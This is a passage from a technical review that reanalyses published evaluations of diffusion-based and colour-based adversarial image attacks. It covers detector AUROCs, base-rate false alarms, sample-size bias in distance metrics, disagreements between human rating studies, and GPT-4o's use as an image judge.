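Wang and colleagues published one of the few comparisons of both families of detector on the same attacked images. They attacked photographs from 100 ImageNet classes with five methods that use a generative model. CDA, TTP and M3D use a GAN to produce the perturbation. Diff-PGD repeatedly adds noise to the photograph and removes it with a diffusion model while searching for a perturbation. The fifth method is DiffAttack (Chen). The table gives the AUROC for separating attacked images from natural ones.

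| Detector | CDA | TTP | M3D | DiffAttack (Chen) | Diff-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-Detection | 0.705 | 0.674 | 0.692 | 0.396 | 0.526 |
| LGrad | 0.614 | 0.608 | 0.607 | 0.559 | 0.584 |
| Universal detector | 0.795 | 0.817 | 0.831 | 0.920 | 0.553 |
| DIRE | 0.898 | 0.910 | 0.913 | 0.910 | 0.914 |
| SPAD | 0.939 | 0.906 | 0.898 | 0.886 | 0.888 |
| EPS-AD | 0.967 | 0.700 | 0.727 | 0.470 | 0.151 |
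| Perturbation Forgery | 0.988 | 0.968 | 0.936 | 0.922 | 0.922 |

The DiffAttack column matters most here. The GAN attacks change each pixel of a photograph by at most 4/255, so their images are not unrestricted adversarial examples, and Diff-PGD normally limits pixel changes too.

Perturbation Forgery has the highest AUROC on DiffAttack, but it leads the Universal detector by only 0.002. With 1,000 attacked and 1,000 natural images, the margin of error on an AUROC of 0.92 is about 0.013, so this test can't rank the two. An AUROC of 0.92 is also modest for practical use. If the scores for attacked and natural images follow normal curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC catches about 64% of attacked images at a 5% false-alarm rate and 38% at 1%.

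EPS-AD's results vary the most from one attack to another. Its AUROC was at least 0.99 on eight ordinary pixel-limited attacks, slightly worse than guessing on DiffAttack, and only 0.151 on Diff-PGD. An AUROC that low means that EPS-AD usually rated the attacked image as more natural than the real photograph. Reversing its scores would give 0.849, so they did separate attacked images from real ones, but in the wrong direction. A plausible reason is that Diff-PGD runs the picture through a diffusion model, which makes it more probable under EPS-AD's own diffusion model. A detector that flags unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones might catch both kinds of attack, but it would also raise more false alarms.

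DIRE's AUROC is about 0.9 on all five attacks, including the GAN attacks, in which no diffusion model had processed the photograph, so DIRE cannot have been responding only to traces of diffusion in this test. It probably also responded to the adversarial noise, or to some difference in how the two groups of files were prepared. A flag from an "AI-image detector" therefore does not prove that a generator made the image.

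The exact numbers call for some caution because DIRE has the same AUROC on TTP and DiffAttack to four decimal places, and Perturbation Forgery's AUROCs on the two diffusion attacks also match to four places. These matches may be coincidences or copying errors.

When Wang and colleagues trained their method without the step that restricts the noise to sharp edges, the AUROC on DiffAttack dropped from 0.922 to 0.523, while on CDA it barely changed. They attribute this difference to CDA spreading its noise over the whole picture, while the other attacks concentrate theirs in small areas. However, passing a photograph through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder alone also tends to change fine texture and edges most. The study compares attacked images only with natural photographs, so part of the 0.922 may come from detecting the autoencoder's reconstruction rather than the attack.

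The comparison includes two GAN-based attacks on face recognition, Adv-Makeup and AMT-GAN, which alter a person's appearance, mainly the make-up. Perturbation Forgery reached an AUROC of 0.976 on Adv-Makeup and 0.922 on AMT-GAN. Two detectors designed for forged faces did much worse on Adv-Makeup, with 0.525 and 0.618, and reached 0.882 and 0.651 on AMT-GAN. The first of these was close to guessing on Adv-Makeup despite its higher score on AMT-GAN, so a detector that works on one generative edit may fail on another.

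### A diffusion-inversion detector on DiffAttack

Lorenz, Durall and Keuper tested a detector that, like DIRE, inverts each image to noise with a pretrained diffusion model and then denoises it. DIRE then subtracts the reconstruction from the original, whereas they trained an ordinary classifier on the reconstructions themselves to separate those of clean photographs from those of attacked ones.

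The dataset for each attack had 10,000 clean photographs and 10,000 successfully attacked images, with 10% kept for testing. On DiffAttack (Chen), the detector caught 100% of the attacked images and falsely flagged 0.2% of the clean ones, with an AUROC of 1.00. It did slightly worse on the pixel-limited attacks when the changes were small. It caught 95.0% of images attacked with PGD at 1/255 and falsely flagged 8.7% of clean ones. For C&W, it caught 90.1% and falsely flagged 12.4%.

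The perfect result on DiffAttack may have a trivial cause. The attack produced images of 224 by 224 pixels, but the diffusion model needed 256 by 256, so Lorenz and colleagues added black strips on the left and at the bottom. Their test procedure then cropped each image to its centre, which would leave about 16 pixels of each strip. They do not make clear whether the clean photographs had the same strips. If they did not, the classifier could have reached 100% by learning to recognise the strips.

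Even without this problem, the comparison lacked a control set of images passed through Stable Diffusion without the attack. The DiffAttack images had passed through Stable Diffusion but the clean photographs had not, so the classifier may have learned to detect traces of Stable Diffusion, the attack, or both.

The detector's training data also included DiffAttack images. When Lorenz and colleagues trained it on five other attacks, it performed very poorly on attacks outside its training data. They present the detector as a complement to other defences.

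Attacking an image and generating one can shift its reconstruction error in opposite directions. DIRE relies on generated images having smaller errors than photographs. *DiffDefense* (2023), which tests a defence that reconstructs each input with a diffusion model, found that attacked images had larger errors than clean ones, and that the error separated the two with an AUROC of 0.99 or more for several pixel-limited attacks. An adversarial image from a diffusion model is both attacked and generated, so the two effects may partly cancel, and a simple threshold on the error could miss it.

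### Attacks without a published detector test

A short search, which included work from 2025 and 2026, found no tests of either family of detector on images from AdvDiff, ACA or NatADiff, though some may exist. For AdvDiff, the closest evidence comes from the purification defence that Dai and colleagues tested. The drop in the attack's success rate means that purification changed the victim model's label on at least 58% of the images. A defender could flag any image whose label changes after purification, but the false-alarm rate would depend on how often purification also changes the labels of clean photographs, which the success rates do not measure.

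Results on ordinary generated images also give some idea of what to expect. AdvDiff uses a latent diffusion model, and a detector that Corvi and colleagues trained on images from such a model had an AUROC of 0.999 on new images from that model. Unless AdvDiff's small pushes disturb the generator's traces, a detector of this kind should flag nearly all of the generator's images, attacked or not. The same detector had an AUROC of only 0.819 on ADM images and 0.742 on DALL-E 2 images, so an attack built on a different generator could give a very different result.

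Images optimised against a detector can defeat it, as the benchmark *RAID* (2025) found for seven AI-image detectors. A test on any fixed set of detectors therefore does not settle whether detectors will flag the images.

### Comparing photographs, controls and attacked images

To find out what a detector responds to, the evaluator has to run it on real photographs, unattacked controls and attacked images. These invented results are for a threshold at which the detector flags 5% of photographs, and they show how to read its flag rates on the controls and attacked images.

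| Photographs flagged | Controls flagged | Attacked images flagged | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 5% | The detector responds to neither the generator nor the attack |
| 5% | 70% | 71% | It responds to the generator |
| 5% | 6% | 70% | It responds to the attack |
| 5% | 40% | 70% | It responds to both |
| 5% | 70% | 40% | It responds to the generator, and the attack weakens the trace |

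A paper that left out the controls would report 5% and 71% in the second case and 5% and 70% in the third. These results look nearly the same, but the detector in the second case does not help find attacks. Controls are likely to trigger AI-image detectors in practice too. *TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which such detectors flagged real photographs that a generative model had processed without changing their content.

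The cause of a flag also affects what a defender can conclude from it. Many people use diffusion models to enlarge, repair or restyle their pictures, and a detector that responds to the generator will flag those pictures too.

Alongside the three rates, the evaluator should report the AUROC for controls against attacked images, which isolates the attack's effect. Measuring small differences between the rates requires many images. If the detector flags about 70% of 1,000 controls and about 70% of 1,000 attacked images, the margin of error on the difference is about four percentage points.

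Tests of detectors that use the victim's activations, such as LID, benefit from including ordinary photographs that the victim misclassifies. A photograph of a shark on sand, for example, may produce unusual activations even though nobody attacked it. If the detector flags these photographs about as often as the attacked images, it is responding to difficult images in general.

### Images that a generator changed only in part

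Some edits target only part of a photograph, as when an inpainting model replaces a region that the user has marked. The final picture can be produced in two ways. Splicing pastes the new region into the original photograph, so every pixel outside the region stays unchanged. Full regeneration keeps the model's whole output, in which the rest of the scene looks nearly the same but consists of new pixels.

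Attacks such as DiffAttack (Chen) and ACA keep the decoder's whole output, so their images are fully regenerated. An attack that changes only the background and pastes the original object back in would produce a spliced image. An evaluator needs to know which kind of image an attack produces, because different tools work on each.

Mareen and colleagues built a collection of about 272,000 inpainted images from 3,124 photographs and used it to test AI-image detectors and forgery-localisation methods. They did not score the detectors on spliced images, because detectors judge the picture as a whole and consistently fail when most of it is authentic. By contrast, forgery-localisation methods, which mark the pixels that someone has altered, did better on spliced images than on fully regenerated ones, where the boundary between old and new pixels disappears. The best method on spliced images, CAT-Net,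 had an average F1 of 0.89 on them and 0.02 on fully regenerated images. F1 is 1 when the marked area matches the altered area exactly and 0 when the two do not overlap.

Mareen and colleagues raised the score of another localisation method, MMFusion, from 0.13 to 0.74 on fully regenerated images by training it on such images. When the training images came from only one family of generators, though, performance was much lower on images from other families. Methods trained only on replaced objects also tended to mark objects even when the inpainted region was a random rectangle in the background. This bias could make them miss the changed region in adversarial images, where the attack may leave the object alone and change its surroundings.

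Four AI-image detectors appear both in this study and in Wang and colleagues' test on DiffAttack. In the comparison below, a detector's result on one set of images poorly predicts its result on another, even though both sets started as real photographs and passed through a version of Stable Diffusion or a similar model. The middle column covers images in which Stable Diffusion 2 replaced an object, and the last column averages the results over all the generators tested.

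| Detector | AUROC on DiffAttack (Chen) | AUROC on Stable Diffusion 2 inpainting | Average AUROC on all inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-Detection | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| LGrad | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Universal detector | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| DIRE | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

DIRE is among the best detectors on DiffAttack images but no better than guessing on inpainted images, while LGrad does the reverse. DIRE may respond to adversarial noise that the DiffAttack images have and the inpainted images don't. The studies may also have used different trained versions of the detectors, and different image sizes or file formats. Separating these causes would require running the same detectors on DiffAttack images and their unattacked controls.

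Newer detectors do much better on the inpainted images. B-Free had an AUROC of 1.00 on images from Stable Diffusion 2, but between 0.85 and 0.88 when FLUX.1, a newer family of models, had replaced the object. An attack tested only against CNN-Detection and DIRE could therefore appear to evade AI-image detectors just because those two are weak. Each test should include at least one detector that reliably flags images from the attack's own generator. The evaluator can check this on the unattacked controls before looking at any attacked image.

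### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector that does well in a balanced test can still raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If a service receives 100,000 images, of which 100 are attacked, a detector that catches 90% of attacked images with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag 90 attacked images and 4,995 clean ones.

1. The detector flags 90 of the 100 attacked images.
2. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900 images, which is 4,995.
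3. Of the 5,085 flagged images, 90 are attacked, or about 1.8%.

Fewer than 2% of the flags are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of attacked and ordinary images, about 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct. The example detector is also better than any in Wang and colleagues' comparison on DiffAttack. It catches 90% of attacked images at a 5% false-alarm rate, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.98 if the scores follow normal curves of equal width.

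Harmless generated images make an AI-image detector even less useful for finding attacks. If 5,000 of the 100,000 images are harmless generated pictures and the detector flags 90% of them too, it raises another 4,500 flags. Attacked images then make up less than 1% of all flagged images. The extra flags correctly mark generated pictures, but they don't help anyone find an attack.

Here, the share of correct flags depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. Catching all 100 attacked images instead of 90 would raise that share only from 1.8% to 2.0%. With 90 caught, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09% for half of the flags to be correct.

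Few published tests are large enough to measure a rate that low. Lorenz and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 0.2% for DiffAttack, or 2 false alarms among about 1,000 clean photographs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.7%. Over that range, if 100 of 100,000 images were attacked and the detector caught them all, between 12% and 81% of its flags would be right. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.09%, an evaluator would need about 3,300 clean photographs with no false alarms. Clean photographs are much easier to collect than attacked images, so a detector test can include many more of them.

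## Where the measurements disagree, and why

Distances, quality scores, human ratings and detectors often rank attacks differently. The clearest example is SCOOTER, in which Fazlija and colleagues also computed seven automated scores for the six attacks their participants had rated. Participants found NCF images the most modified and AdvPP images the least, but the automated scores together ranked NCF best and AdvPP second worst.

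Three of the seven scores are distances between the attacked images and the study's 2,966 photographs. Fazlija and colleagues computed them with code from Stein and colleagues, using features from DINOv2 instead of Inception. The Fréchet distance uses the FID formula, and the kernel distance works like KID. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both sets of features onto many lines and measures how far one set's values would have to move along each line to match the other's. Lower is better for all three.

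In the table, the human gap is the average rating of photographs minus that of attacked images, so a larger gap means a more visible attack. The number of images for each attack is its success rate times 2,966. These add up to 6,922, two short of the published total, so rounding has had almost no effect.

| Attack | Human gap | Images | Fréchet distance | Kernel distance | Sliced Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
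| NCF | 2.72 | 2,735 | 147 | 0.067 | 0.158 |
| cAdv | 2.59 | 914 | 548 | 0.074 | 0.168 |
| DiffAttack | 2.39 | 1,341 | 696 | 0.408 | 0.341 |
| SemanticAdv | 1.98 | 421 | 1,329 | 0.041 | 0.129 |
| ACA | 1.87 | 1,270 | 793 | 0.235 | 0.261 |
| AdvPP | 1.11 | 241 | 1,865 | 0.049 | 0.158 |

The Fréchet distance ranks the attacks in nearly the reverse of the human order. Its rank correlation with the human gap is −0.94, where +1 would be perfect agreement. Fazlija and colleagues also combined all seven scores into a Borda score, which gives each attack points for its rank on each score. NCF got 29 points, cAdv 18, DiffAttack 17, SemanticAdv 16, AdvPP 14 and ACA 11. They call NCF's low Fréchet distance "especially alarming" and conclude that researchers cannot rely on objective metrics alone.

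That conclusion may well be right, but much of this table is poor evidence for it.

### The Fréchet distance follows the number of images

The attacks' image sets differ greatly in size, and the Fréchet distance comes out too high when a set is small. AdvPP has 241 images for DINOv2's 1,024 features, so its covariance matrix has no spread in at least 784 directions. NCF has more than eleven times as many images. Across the six attacks, the rank correlation between the number of images and the Fréchet distance is −0.83, so attacks with more images tended to score better.

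A rough calculation suggests how much of the score this could explain. If a distance consisted only of small-sample bias that shrinks in proportion to the number of images, multiplying the two would give about the same product for every attack. The products are 402,000 for NCF, 449,000 for AdvPP, 501,000 for cAdv and 560,000 for SemanticAdv. The raw distances of these four attacks differ by a factor of almost 13, but the products differ by a factor of only 1.4. DiffAttack and ACA stand apart, at 933,000 and about 1,007,000, so their images probably do lie further from the photographs than the counts alone would imply. (The proportional rule breaks down when a set has fewer images than features, as three of these sets do, so only the broad pattern deserves any trust.)

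The number of images also limits how many subjects the set can cover. The reference photographs cover almost 1,000 classes, but 241 images can cover at most 241. AdvPP would therefore get a high distance even if it had returned its source photographs unchanged.

The kernel distance depends less on the number of images than the Fréchet distance does, and it ranks the attacks differently. AdvPP and SemanticAdv have the two worst Fréchet distances but the two best kernel distances. The rank correlation with the human gap is +0.20 for the kernel distance and about +0.06 for the sliced Wasserstein distance. With only six attacks, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 in either direction to be unlikely by chance, so neither distance shows a clear relationship with the human ranking.

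All of this is arithmetic on published figures, and it remains unconfirmed until somebody recomputes the scores with equal numbers of images.

### Which estimators the study used

The kernel distance has two common versions. The unbiased one leaves out the comparison of each image with itself, while the biased one includes it and so comes out too high for small sets. Fazlija and colleagues do not say which they used. The choice hardly matters for the two smallest sets, AdvPP and SemanticAdv, because the biased version would have raised their distances the most, and they have the lowest distances anyway.

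The other four scores are precision, recall, density and coverage, and their published values don't fit the paper's description of the method. The paper says that it used all the images, with a sphere around each photograph that reaches its fifth-nearest neighbour. AdvPP's density is 1.394, so with five neighbours an average AdvPP image lies inside about seven spheres. For all 241 AdvPP images, that adds up to about 1,680 spheres. Even if none of these were counted twice, at most 1,680 of the 2,966 spheres, or 57%, could contain an AdvPP image. Yet the published coverage, which is the share of spheres that contain at least one, is 98.3%.

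The same calculation for SemanticAdv gives at most 76%, but the published figure is 96.9%. The code may have cut both sets down to the size of the smaller one, or it may have swapped the photographs and the attacked images. In the first case, the study would have scored AdvPP against only 241 photographs and NCF against 2,735, and the spheres would have had very different sizes. Swapping the two sets would leave the Fréchet distance unchanged but exchange precision and recall.

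DiffAttack's density is also odd. Two samples from the same source, such as two sets of photographs, should score about 1, but DiffAttack scores 6.33. The Borda score treats higher density as better, so DiffAttack gets full marks on this measure. The Borda total is hard to interpret because four of its seven scores come from this group.

### The part of the conflict that remains

The attacks rank in the same order by number of images and by Fréchet distance, except for cAdv. It has fewer images than DiffAttack and ACA but a better distance than either, so the number of images cannot explain its better distance. The kernel and sliced Wasserstein distances also place both cAdv and NCF well ahead of DiffAttack and ACA. People, however, judged NCF and cAdv to be the most visibly modified of the six.

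DINOv2's features may explain the disagreement. Its training partly rewarded it for producing matching features for differently coloured versions of the same picture, so recolouring a photograph probably changes its features little. DiffAttack and ACA send the whole picture through Stable Diffusion, which redraws fine texture everywhere and, in ACA's case, much of the scene. SCOOTER's participants, by contrast, were looking for recoloured areas.

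The distances for DiffAttack and ACA may also include damage from Stable Diffusion itself, since the study has no unattacked control.

The human gap also rises with the number of images (rank correlation +0.71). This is unsurprising, since an attack that changes pictures heavily will succeed more often and be easier to see. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that success against a classifier does not correlate with imperceptibility. Their figures suggest a trade-off between the two, though six attacks are too few to establish one.

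An evaluator could untangle most of this from the published images, without collecting a single new rating:

1. Draw 241 images at random from each attack, compute an unbiased kernel distance, and repeat with many draws to see how much the ranking moves.
2. For each attack, take the untouched originals of its successful images and score them against all 2,966 photographs. The result is the distance that the attack would get for changing nothing.
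3. Send the same originals through each diffusion pipeline with the attack switched off, and score those too.

If NCF still beats DiffAttack and ACA at equal sample sizes, the case against these metrics becomes much stronger. If AdvPP moves to the top, unequal sample sizes caused the most striking part of the published conflict.

### Two verdicts on cAdv

Studies with human raters have also disagreed about the same attack. Bhattad and colleagues, who introduced cAdv, found that workers had a hard time telling its images from real ones. In SCOOTER, cAdv came second to last. Both studies seem to have used the same version of the attack, which protects four of eight colour regions and uses 50 colour hints to guide the recolouring. Workers in the first study preferred that version's images 47.3% of the time.

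| | cAdv's own study | SCOOTER |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which of these two images is realistic? | How modified is this image? |
| Viewing time | three seconds | no limit; about six seconds on average |
| Victim | an ordinary ResNet-50 | a hardened ResNet-50 |
| Goal of the attack | a chosen wrong class | any wrong class |
| Success rate | 99.8% | 30.8% |
| Photographs | 200, from ten classes | 914 successes, from up to 2,966 photographs |
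| Preparation | none described | colour-vision test, examples of modified images, entry test |
| Result | attacked image preferred in 47.3% of trials | −1.67, against 0.92 for photographs |

Sensitivity, or d′, puts the two results on roughly the same scale. Choosing the attacked image 47.3% of the time corresponds to a d′ of about 0.1. In SCOOTER, the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.83 for cAdv images and 1.23 for photographs, so the gap of 2.59 points is about 2.5 standard deviations. At that difference, raters would choose the attacked image in only about 4% of paired trials. Ratings on a five-point scale fit the model behind d′ badly, but no reasonable correction would bring 4% close to 47%.

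The first study probably paired unrelated pictures, which pulls scores towards 50%, and this must explain part of the difference. The test could still detect damage, though. Heavy pixel noise lowered the preference to 33.2%, while cAdv stayed close to 50% even though its largest pixel change was 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, larger than any the noise made. The images in that study were therefore probably less conspicuous than the ones in SCOOTER.

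The difference in victim models could explain the disagreement. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, cAdv nearly always reached its target class, and it stopped once the classifier's confidence had settled. More than two thirds of the attempts on the hardened model failed, even though any wrong answer counted as a success. SCOOTER's participants rated only the successes, which presumably needed stronger colours. The difference in attack goals works against this explanation, because reaching one particular wrong class usually takes a larger change than reaching any wrong class.

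Colour blindness among the workers may also have contributed to the difference. cAdv changes only colour, and Bhattad and colleagues describe no test for colour blindness. A few workers who could not see the changes would have moved the result slightly closer to 50%, but they cannot explain most of the difference.

The two studies also disagree about SemanticAdv. Bhattad and colleagues call its images unrealistic and easy for people to spot. They print examples but collected no ratings of the images. In SCOOTER, participants' ratings gave SemanticAdv a gap of 1.98, smaller than cAdv's, though SemanticAdv's low success rate biases that comparison somewhat in its favour.

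Repeating SCOOTER's cAdv study with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the victim model would show whether the study design or the victim model matters more. A gap that stayed near 2.6 would mean the older test was too insensitive, while a much smaller gap would mean both studies' results were correct for the images they used.

### GPT-4o as a judge

Fazlija and colleagues also gave every image to GPT-4o, one at a time, with a text version of the participants' instructions and the same scale from −2 to +2. They count an answer as correct if a photograph gets a positive rating or an attacked image gets a negative one, so "unsure" always counts as wrong. The last two columns are calculated by subtraction.

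| Images | Correct | Average rating | GPT-4o's gap | Human gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 95.8% | 1.81 | | |
| NCF | 94.7% | −1.50 | 3.31 | 2.72 |
| cAdv | 90.2% | −1.41 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| SemanticAdv | 89.1% | −0.91 | 2.71 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 88.7% | −1.51 | 3.32 | 2.39 |
| ACA | 61.4% | −0.63 | 2.44 | 1.87 |
| AdvPP | 29.5% | 0.50 | 1.31 | 1.11 |

GPT-4o's gaps have a rank correlation of +0.83 with the human gaps, which is better than any of the distances. GPT-4o and people disagree mainly about DiffAttack, which GPT-4o's ratings make the most visible attack by a small margin, while people found it less visible than both NCF and cAdv.

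GPT-4o's 29.5% on AdvPP is a failure for anyone who wants to sort individual images, but the cut-off at zero is partly responsible. GPT-4o gave photographs an average rating of 1.81 out of 2, so even a mildly positive rating suggests that an image is not a real photograph. It rated AdvPP images 1.31 points lower than photographs on average, slightly more than the gap in people's ratings. With 241 images, the standard error of that gap is only about 0.1, so an equivalence test with SCOOTER's margin of 0.2 would reject AdvPP on GPT-4o's ratings too. GPT-4o's ratings and the participants' ratings lead to the same result for all six attacks.

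The AdvPP ratings have a standard deviation of 1.52, more than twice the 0.63 for photographs. GPT-4o apparently rated some AdvPP images as clearly modified and others as completely real, which the near-zero average does not show.

GPT-4o rated the photographs only once and had no memory of other images, so its baseline is the same for every attack. This is an advantage over the participants, whose baseline shifted from study to study.

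However, these results do not justify replacing people with a model. They cover only six attacks, five of which people noticed very easily, so they give little evidence of how GPT-4o would rate an attack that people cannot see. It might call such images modified because of patterns that are invisible to people, or pass images that a person would reject for a sixth finger. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and an evaluator who prefers a newer model can check it against the published human ratings first. The evaluator should report the model's false-alarm rate on photographs alongside its catch rate. It makes sense to use the model as a cheap first test, because an attack that already fails with the model probably isn't worth the cost of a SCOOTER study.

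### Conflicts caused by comparing attacks of different strength

Some disagreements are between automated scores. Lower FID and lower NIQE are both supposed to indicate better images, but the two had a rank correlation of −0.75 across the seven pixel-limited attacks that Dai, Zhang and colleagues compared. OPS had the worst FID and the best NIQE.

The two scores respond to different kinds of damage, but the attacks also differed greatly in strength, from a 32% success rate for PGD to 96% for OPS at the common limit of 16/255. Dai, Zhang and colleagues then varied the limit from 2/255 to 32/255 and plotted each attack's success rate against image quality. PGD had looked clean at the common limit because it was a weak attack. With much smaller limits, the stronger attacks matched its 32% success rate and beat it on the quality measures shown.

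Matching attacks by success rate may also bring the scores into agreement. In a second experiment, the researchers made images on a different classifier and compared attacks that all succeeded about 63% of the time. "OPS+" and "MDCSMEF+" are versions with the paper's own addition, which discourages large pixel changes. CAME, TESSER and PS Attack are earlier attacks designed to be hard to see.

| Attack at about 63% success | LPIPS (lower is better) | NIQE (lower is better) |
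|---|---|---|
| OPS+ | 0.042 | 4.83 |
| MDCSMEF+ | 0.113 | 5.28 |
| CAME | 0.156 | 6.40 |
| TESSER | 0.162 | 5.32 |
| PS Attack | 0.320 | 8.23 |

Only CAME and TESSER change places between the two columns, and the rank correlation is 0.90, compared with 0.46 between LPIPS and NIQE for the seven attacks at the common limit. The two experiments use different attacks and classifiers, so this is at most a hint that evaluators should match success rates before blaming the metrics for a disagreement. Dai, Zhang and colleagues list their lack of human ratings as a limitation, so their curves cannot show which score people would agree with.

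SCOOTER did not match success rates either. Matching them would require new images and new ratings, since most of the diffusion attacks have no single adjustable setting like the pixel limit.

### A study in which ratings and a quality score agreed

In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) present AIR, a method that alters a portrait so that face-swapping software no longer extracts the right identity from it. AIR relights the face with a neural network and adds faint noise, limited to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared it with two earlier methods, CMUA and Disrupt Attack, which add noise of up to 0.05.

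The study's 72 participants all used the same monitor in the same room. Each image appeared for two seconds, and participants then had ten seconds to rate its artefacts from 1 (none) to 5 (strong and everywhere). Everyone rated 100 images, 25 untouched portraits and 25 from each method. The researchers rotated the versions so that each group of four participants covered all 400 images, giving 18 ratings per image.

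| Images | Rated 4 or 5 | d′ | CLIP-IQA (higher is better) | Total variation (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched portraits | 7.4% | 0 | not given | not given |
| AIR | 34.5% | 1.05 | 0.54 | 47.8 |
| CMUA | 61.1% | 1.73 | 0.37 | 156.3 |
| Disrupt Attack | 74.1% | 2.09 | 0.22 | 61.0 |

(The d′ column is calculated from the ratings.)

CLIP-IQA ranks the methods in the same order as the participants did. Total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, matches their ranking only for the top method. CMUA's noise varies far more from pixel to pixel than Disrupt Attack's, yet participants found Disrupt Attack's images worse.

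The agreement is modest evidence, because a score that ordered three methods at random would match the participants' ranking one time in six. Still, the design removes several possible causes of SCOOTER's conflict. All three methods altered the same portraits, nobody dropped the failures, and every group had the same number of images. Two of the three methods also damage images with plain noise, which a quality score should detect.

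AIR is the least visible of the three attacks, and on one face-swapping model it was also the most successful. It succeeded on 79.6% of portraits, compared with 37.5% for Disrupt Attack and 15.7% for CMUA. Differences in strength therefore do not explain AIR's lead either, and matching the success rates could only widen it. Disrupt Attack is both more successful and more visible than CMUA, so the order of those two is less certain.

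Participants reported strong artefacts almost five times as often for AIR images as for untouched portraits, which doesn't support Lyu and colleagues' claim that AIR has minimal impact on image quality. CLIP-IQA could not have revealed the problem because the paper gives no score for the untouched portraits.

### Training a score on people's ratings

If existing scores match human judgments poorly, researchers can train a new one on ratings of adversarial images. Li, Zhang and colleagues did this in 2023 for physical attacks, such as patterns painted on a car. Their Physical Attack Naturalness (PAN) dataset contains people's ratings of such attacks in driving scenes and recordings of where the raters looked. They trained a network to predict the ratings and to attend to the same places as the raters. Generated and edited photographs have different flaws, so a score trained on physical attacks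 can't be assumed to work on them.

Fazlija and colleagues suggest training a score on the SCOOTER ratings. Each image has few ratings, which makes the target noisy, and all the attacked images come from six attacks with obvious signatures.

The larger danger is that a score can look accurate for the wrong reason. Across the six studies, photographs had an average rating of 0.87 and attacked images −1.26. A model that detected only whether an image came from one of the six attacks, without measuring how natural it looked, would explain about 43% of the variance in single ratings, equivalent to a correlation of 0.65. A paper could easily present that as good agreement with people.

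Each test should therefore train the score on five attacks, predict the ratings for the sixth, and report the correlation within that attack as well as across all images. Even so, only six such tests are possible. Attacks may also be optimised against the score, because Fazlija and colleagues propose such a score partly as a way to make attacks less visible.

### Checks that separate the causes

Most of these conflicts have more than one possible cause, and a check helps if its result would differ depending on the cause.

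| Conflict | Possible causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The Fréchet distance puts NCF first and AdvPP last; people do the reverse | Unequal numbers of images; missing classes; features that ignore colour | Score equal numbers of images, and score each attack's untouched originals. If AdvPP's originals also score badly, the set is to blame and not the attack |
| All three distances prefer cAdv to DiffAttack and ACA; people do not | Features that ignore colour; damage from Stable Diffusion itself | Score unattacked controls. If they score as badly as the attacked images, the generator is the cause |
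| cAdv was nearly indistinguishable in its own study and second to last in SCOOTER | Unmatched pairs; a hardened victim | Run the SCOOTER protocol on cAdv images made against an ordinary classifier |
| GPT-4o is right on 29.5% of AdvPP images, yet its average ratings separate them from photographs | A cut-off at zero | Move the cut-off until 5% of photographs fail, then count the attacked images caught |
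| FID and NIQE rank pixel-limited attacks in opposite orders | Attacks of unequal strength; sensitivity to different kinds of damage | Vary the limit and compare at equal success. Any conflict that remains comes from the scores |
| Total variation and people disagree about CMUA and Disrupt Attack | Fine noise that raises the score more than it bothers people | Apply the two kinds of noise at several strengths and collect ratings at each |
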